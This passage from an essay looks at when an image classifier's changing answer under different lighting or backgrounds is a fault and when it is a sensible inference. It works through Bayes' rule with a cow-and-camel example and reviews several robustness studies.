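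The strict view makes sense for a whole product, such as a car. Hitting a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not the camera's mistake was excusable, and the car's maker can add a brighter headlight or a second sensor. But that harm is a poor reason to fault the classifier for lacking information that its picture never contained.

For color labels, even the premise about matching the object is questionable. In *Color Constancy as Counterfactual*, Cohen criticizes philosophers who treat stable color appearance as evidence that color doesn't depend on the light and dismiss unstable cases as misperception. He objects that calling those cases misperception assumes the conclusion. On his account, a person looking at a half-shaded cup sees the two regions as different in color but judges that they would look alike under the same light. If so, people should match appearances more quickly and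 easily than surfaces, and he cites Arend and Reeves's results as confirmation.

Whether the viewer sees two colors or a single color under two amounts of light, perception registers both what stays the same and what changes. Cohen adds that perception doesn't merge the two into one in-between value, although a single constancy score can make it look that way. A color name can therefore refer to either the appearance or the surface, but the word "mug" has no such double meaning, so this argument does little to excuse a changed object name.

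### Treating some changes as good guesses

The opposing view is that a classifier's answer should sometimes change when only the light or the scene does. One picture often fits several labels, and a classifier meant to make few errors should use the light and the scene as evidence about which label is likelier. A small dark shape in the sky is probably a bird at noon but more likely a bat at dusk. Light can also help through shadows, which the people in Tarr and colleagues' experiments seemed to use to work out an object's shape.

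Daoust (2017), in *Seeing Things As We Do*, defends a related view of human vision, that perception should be judged by whether it helps the perceiver act. Philosophers and psychologists often assume instead that perception is accurate when it matches a physical property of the object. But people's constancy is usually only partial, so that assumption implies that they misperceive almost all the time, which Daoust rejects. Partial constancy is often enough for action. For example, a shopper can pick out the ripe bananas even if their yellow shifts slightly under the store's lamps.

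One can fairly object that a useful answer may still be wrong, as a clock running two minutes slow is. Testers don't need to settle that dispute to accept Daoust's conclusion that the constancy index describes where a response lies between two reference points and doesn't by itself show how good the response is. For example, an index of 0.7 may be enough for sorting bananas but inadequate for matching paint.

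A more practical worry is that a manufacturer could defend any failure as a sensible guess. To support that defense, the manufacturer would need measurements of how strong the evidence was from the scene and from the object.

### Judging by the task and the place of use

Those numbers vary from place to place. A cue helps only where it usually appears with the label, and how serious each kind of mistake is depends on the job. The same change in the same model's answer can therefore be useful to one buyer and a fault for another.

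A seller could also abuse this view by choosing a flattering place after seeing the results. Daoust discusses a similar worry in the philosophy of color, where any choice of "standard" viewers and lighting is partly arbitrary, and replies that different sciences can use different models of color for different purposes. A buyer can guard against abuse more simply, by writing down the place of use before the test. The maker of a general-purpose model can't list every place, but can test a range of them and report the worst result.

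The three views conflict less than they seem to. The strict view is right about which answers are wrong, but it doesn't settle whether the classifier could have done better. That depends on the evidence in the picture and on how common each object is where the camera will be used.

### Cows, camels and grass

A standard example in this field is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Photographs usually show cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so the background is a strong clue. Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine it with the animal's own appearance:

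combined odds = odds from the scene × odds from the animal

Suppose 19 of every 20 animals on grass are cows and the other is a camel, so the odds of cow to camel are 19:1. If the animal in the picture is blurred, and a camel would produce such a blur four times as often as a cow, the combined odds are 19:4 in favor of cow. If the picture is sharp, and the animal's appearance favors camel by 1,000:1, the combined odds are 1,000:19 in favor of camel.

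| Picture of the animal | Evidence from the animal | Scene | Odds from the scene | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 4:1 for camel | Grass | 19:1 for cow | Cow (83%) |
| Sharp | 1,000:1 for camel | Grass | 19:1 for cow | Camel (98%) |
| Blurred | 4:1 for camel | Grass where both animals are equally common | 1:1 | Camel (80%) |
| Blurred | 4:1 for camel | Sand | 19:1 for camel | Camel (99%) |

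A perfect reasoner therefore labels the same blurred animal differently on grass and on sand. On grass it answers "cow", which is wrong if the animal is a camel. But 19 of every 23 animals that look like this on grass are cows, so calling them all "camel" would be wrong far more often.

Many context tests can't show this. If the tester pastes only camels onto grass, the test contains the 4 animals the rule gets wrong and none of the 19 it gets right. Even a perfect reasoner would lose accuracy on such a test, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the classifier uses context badly.

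The calculation also shows when relying on the scene becomes a fault. On this grass, the best answer switches to "camel" once the animal's appearance favors camel by more than 19:1. A classifier that still answers "cow" at 1,000:1 treats the grass as at least 50 times stronger evidence than it is.

The switching point can move when one error is worse than the other. If missing a camel is more than 4.75 times (19 divided by 4) as bad as missing a cow, "camel" is the better answer even for the blurred animal on grass, although it is probably a cow.

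Multiplying the odds is exact only if the scene doesn't affect how each animal looks. Tall grass that hides the legs breaks this condition, because the grass both supplies the scene odds and weakens the evidence from the animal.

### Four checks

The effect of context should shrink as the object gets clearer. To check this, the tester photographs or renders the same objects at several levels of blur, size or brightness, each in a fitting and an unfitting scene. In the example, moving the blurred animal from sand to grass lowers the ideal confidence in "camel" from 99 to 17 percent, while moving the sharp one lowers it only from nearly 100 to 98 percent. If a classifier's confidence still differs widely between the two scenes when the object is large and sharp, the classifier is relying on the scene when it doesn't need to.

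The tester should measure this gap in confidence or accuracy, not on the logit scale. The move from sand to grass divides the ideal odds of "camel" by 361 (19 × 19) whether the animal is blurred or sharp, so the ideal effect doesn't shrink on the logit scale.

Counting is enough to check whether the association holds where the model will be used. Suppose 95 percent of the animals on grass in the training photographs are cows, but a sample from the farm where the camera will hang has 110 cows and 90 camels on grass. The odds that an animal on grass there is a cow are only about 1.2 to 1, so relying on grass to recognize cows will make the classifier less accurate. The tester should repeat the count in different seasons, since animals, light and ground cover all change.

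**Does an ideal observer shift as much?** An ideal observer is a calculation that makes the best possible use of the evidence. To approximate one, the tester can train a classifier on object-only images, check that its confidence is calibrated, and multiply its odds of cow versus camel by the odds for that scene, counted at the place of use. If cows and camels are not equally common in the training set, the tester first divides the classifier's odds by the odds in that set, so that they reflect only the evidence from the animal. The object-only classifier may miss details that a better one would use, which would make relying on the scene look more reasonable than it is.

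**Can the lighting be identified from the representation while the label stays the same?** The tester trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the lamp from the network's internal representation, then tests it on objects it wasn't trained on. If the probe succeeds and the object labels stay the same when the lamp changes, the network represents both the object and the light, much as a person sees both the cup and the shadow in the half-shaded cup example. If the probe fails and the labels still stay the same, the network may have discarded information about the light, which is fine for naming mugs but not for sorting webcam pictures into day and night.

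A successful probe shows that the information needed to correct for the light is present, but not that the network uses it. If the labels still change, the network may not be using that information, and retraining the last layer is worth trying because it takes little compute.

### Networks that keep object and context apart

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, tested whether one network can both ignore a misleading background and use a helpful one. They proposed two conditions. The first, which they call factorization, is that the network should represent object and background in separate subspaces, so that changing the background doesn't change the numbers that describe the object. The second is that the network should give the object a large weight and the background a small but nonzero one, so that the background decides only close cases. The second condition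 fits Bayes' rule well, because if the network adds up evidence on the logit scale, a fixed contribution from the scene matters a lot when the object is blurred and very little when it is sharp.

One dataset had objects from ten classes pasted onto ten colored backgrounds, and another had them pasted onto ten kinds of scenes. During training, each class usually appeared on its own background. One test paired objects and backgrounds at random. The other kept every object on its usual background but damaged the object with blur, noise, fog and similar edits.

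Among 170 small convolutional networks per dataset, those that did better on random backgrounds tended to do worse on damaged objects. The correlation was −0.94 for the dataset with colored backgrounds and −0.88 for the one with scenes. Training methods designed to make networks ignore unreliable cues mostly improved results on random backgrounds and worsened them on damaged objects.

Part of this trade-off comes from the design of the tests. In the test with damaged objects, the background always matches the class, so a program that used only the background would score 100 percent. A high score can therefore mean sensible use of context or complete dependence on it. With colored backgrounds, ordinary training gave 95 percent on damaged objects but only 29 percent on random backgrounds, which looks much more like dependence.

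To measure factorization, Ying and colleagues swapped the objects in pictures and recorded how much the representation varied:

factorization = 1 − (variation within the background's subspace / total variation)

The score is 1 if changing the object never disturbs the part that describes the background. The weighting compares how far the representation moves when the object changes with how far it moves when the background changes. A regression on training method and accuracy with ordinary pictures explained 51 percent of the differences in average test accuracy with colored backgrounds and 70 percent with scenes. Adding both kinds of measurement raised this to 96 and 87 percent. As networks gave more weight to the object, average accuracy rose to a peak and then fell.

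Their direct test of factorization supports the hypothesis only in part. When they rotated the representations of networks trained on scenes so that the object and background subspaces overlapped, performance on random backgrounds fell by 18 percent, but performance on damaged objects rose by 6 percent. Separation clearly helped with unfamiliar backgrounds, but the experiment doesn't show that a network also needs it for damaged objects.

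They also tried to train for both abilities by adding pictures with random backgrounds, and background-only pictures that the network had to label by scene. With realistic scenes, accuracy rose from 35.4 to 36.8 percent on random backgrounds and from 71.9 to 73.9 percent on damaged objects. With colored backgrounds, accuracy rose 14 points on random backgrounds but fell 3 points on damaged objects. One network can therefore improve on both tests, though the gains on both were small.

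### Recognizing the object twice

Another approach separates object from context by classifying both a crop of the object and the whole picture, then combining the answers. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, used a detector to find the object and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 82.4 to 87.0 percent. But the detector had the correct label to help it find the object, so the result shows what perfect localization might achieve, not what a user would get.

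Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, removed that help. The detector now proposes boxes without knowing any class names and gives each one a score w for how likely it is to contain an object. The classifier labels each crop with confidence p. The system keeps the crop with the highest w × p, then uses that crop's label if

w × p > w₁ × p(whole picture)

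where w₁ is the highest box score in the picture. If the chosen crop is also the highest-scoring box, the rule simply takes whichever answer is more confident.

The table gives accuracy in percent for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. Hard ImageNet contains classes that are strongly associated with their backgrounds, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The researchers cropped each picture to its center, a common practice, only for the last column.

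| Test set | Whole picture | Object crop | Combined | Center crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| CounterAnimal, unusual backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 13.8 |

The combination comes close to the better of its two parts on most of these sets and sometimes beats both. But on ObjectNet, cropping to the center of the image works almost as well, without locating the object. Much of that 12-point gain may therefore come from enlarging the object. On ImageNet-A, where the center crop adds only about 3 points, finding the object matters much more.

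Janouskova and colleagues also credit part of the improvement on ordinary pictures to ensembling, the gain from combining any two sets of predictions. In their 2024 paper, accuracy on a difficult collection of mushroom photographs rose from 43.2 to 48.3 percent when they combined predictions from the crop and the whole picture, and to 48.5 percent when they combined two networks that both received the whole picture. Ensembling can therefore account for that entire gain. With unusual backgrounds in Hard ImageNet, combining crop and whole picture reached 88.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 for two whole-picture networks and 86.6 for two crop networks. Using both views helped there, although the detector was again given the correct labels.

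The 2024 paper reports that combining the crop with the whole picture raised the accuracy of BioCLIP, an image-text model for biology, on the mushrooms from 18.6 to 37.8 percent. The second figure can't be right if all the figures use the same measure. The rule always picks either the answer from the crop or the answer from the whole picture. The crops alone scored 16.9 percent and the whole pictures 18.6 percent, so the combination could be right at most 35.5 percent of the time. In the 2025 paper, which uses a different rule and a different way of finding the mushroom, the same model improves only from 18.6 to 18.8 percent.

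Picking the more confident answer also can't correct for a change of place. In the cow example, the crop network labels the blurred animal "camel" with 80 percent confidence, and the whole-picture network labels it "cow" with 83 percent. The rule picks "cow", which is right on ordinary pasture and wrong where camels graze too. Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, deliberately creates this problem by changing each breed's background between training and testing. The whole-picture network scored 37.9 percent and the crop network 94.3. The combination scored 83.0, recovering most of the lost accuracy but still doing worse than the crop network alone.

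Context can also come from outside the picture. Janouskova and colleagues adjusted the mushroom predictions using each photograph's recorded habitat, and accuracy rose from 44.0 to 48.2 percent for crops and from 43.5 to 47.3 percent for whole pictures. A written record makes it easy to estimate how likely each class is in each place, and to replace those estimates when the camera moves. But adjusting predictions for whole pictures risks counting the same evidence twice, because a forest recorded as the habitat may also be visible behind the mushroom.

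### Teaching a network about the light

The two-output network of Zhu and colleagues applies the same idea to lighting. They trained it on images of a rendered house, with each view under ten kinds of light, using labels for the light but not for the objects. They gave one-eighth of the final representation to the light and the rest to the content. For the three naming tasks in the table, they then froze the network and trained only a new last layer. For finding objects, they trained the network further as part of a detector.

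| Task | Standard training | Lighting-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet objects (% correct) | 20.2 ± 0.1 | 21.7 ± 0.4 |
| Naming objects in dark ExDark photographs (% correct) | 28.7 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 0.2 |
| Naming the type of light in ExDark (% correct) | 50.1 ± 0.4 | 52.8 ± 0.2 |
| Finding objects in PASCAL VOC (detection score) | 48.6 ± 0.1 | 48.9 ± 0.2 |

The figures after ± are standard errors over three runs. The gain on ImageNet is probably real but small, and both networks are far below the 76 percent that an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches after training on ImageNet itself. In the dark photographs, where lighting-aware training should matter most, the gain in naming objects is within the error. A last layer that used only the content part did slightly better there, at 29.9 percent. Zhu and colleagues write that the light part sometimes beats the content part on ExDark, but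 in their figures the content part does better both for objects (29.9 against 20.7 percent) and for the type of light (52.1 against 48.6 percent).

The rendered light seems to have mattered. When the researchers replaced it with simple edits of brightness, contrast and color, the gains shrank to about half a point, which is within the variation between runs. In a separate experiment with labeled ImageNet pictures, however, similar edits raised accuracy from 42.3 to 43.5 percent.

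They also ran the probe described above at four depths of the network. With standard training, the probe's accuracy at predicting the lighting fell by nearly half in the last stage. The lighting-aware network kept much more of that information and still classified ImageNet objects slightly more accurately, so a network can retain information about lighting without getting worse at recognition. None of the recognition tests included the same object under two lights, so they don't measure whether the network's labels change less often when the lighting changes.

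### What "spurious" means

Researchers often reject a cue as spurious, but they don't agree on what the word means. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it comes from coincidence or a common cause, rather than from one variable causing the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. This correlation is spurious, yet stable enough to be useful for prediction. Grass may not even be a spurious cue for cows in this sense, since cows are on grass partly because they eat it.

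Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers and found that researchers usually judge a correlation by its practical effects rather than its cause. They describe four senses of "spurious", and whether grass is a spurious cue for "cow" depends on which sense is used.

| Sense | A cue is spurious if | Grass as a cue for "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | it isn't part of the task | Spurious if the task is to recognize the animal by its own appearance |
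| Generalizability | it fails on new data | Depends on where the new data come from |
| Human-likeness | a person wouldn't use it | Not spurious for a blurred animal, since people use scenes too |
| Harmfulness | relying on it causes social or ethical harm | Usually not spurious |

Each sense depends on a choice that papers often leave unstated. What counts as "relevant" depends on the labels. One ImageNet picture of a person holding a fish has the single label "tench", so the person counts as background only because the class list has no suitable label for an angler. "Generalizes" requires saying which collections of pictures are meant, because no cue holds in all of them. "Human-like" requires saying which people are meant, because some findings about visual perception differ between societies.

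Potential harm also limits the argument from Bayes' rule. Most nurses are women, so a classifier that minimizes errors would use a person's gender when a blurred uniform leaves the job unclear. Even if that association holds where the model is used, it may be an unacceptable basis for an answer, and measuring how often gender and job occur together can't settle whether it is.

Janouskova and colleagues argue against dismissing frequent combinations of object and background as "spurious correlations", because context often helps. Their objection holds for a camera that stays in one place, but not for one that moves to a new place. A tester can avoid the dispute by replacing "spurious correlation" with a specific claim, such as "this cue fails on farms where camels graze".

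### Applying the checks

In ImageNet-ES, switching the room lamps on or off changed accuracy sharply at the most sensitive camera setting. The dataset includes photographs of every picture with the lamps on and off, so the lighting carried no information about the label. A mug, for example, was no less likely to appear in a dark room. The changes in accuracy therefore can't be the result of sensible guesses based on the light. Either the photographs lost information, or the classifier failed to use what was left.

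There is some evidence for both causes. The lamps mattered much less with automatic exposure, as expected if poor exposure had destroyed information. But further training on photographs of this kind raised accuracy, so the classifier had also been failing to use information in the photographs. Neither result shows how much of the loss from switching the lamps is due to each cause. A tester could find out more by training a classifier on photographs taken at that one sensitive setting, and could use a probe to check whether the network still encodes the state of the lamps.

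The context result is harder to judge. In ImageNet-OOC1k, most of the errors added by more distant scenes came from pictures in which few image patches favored the correct object. These errors resemble those of an observer who relies on the scene when the object is hard to make out, although the network may have missed objects that were clear. The errors in which many patches favored the correct class look more like faults, especially since a simple rule corrected many of them.

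The other checks are inconclusive on this benchmark. Its pictures pair objects with scenes regardless of fit, so they can't show whether the usual associations hold at a particular farm or warehouse. An ideal observer would need to know how often each object occurs in each scene, and a distance scale made from classifiers' weights doesn't provide those frequencies.

The probe also can't be used on many commercial models, because their makers don't release the internal representation. A tester can still vary the clarity of the object and count how often objects and contexts occur together at the place of use. If nobody knows where the model will be used, the tester can only state the break-even point. For the blurred animal in the example, relying on the grass reduces errors only where more than 80 percent of the animals on grass are cows.
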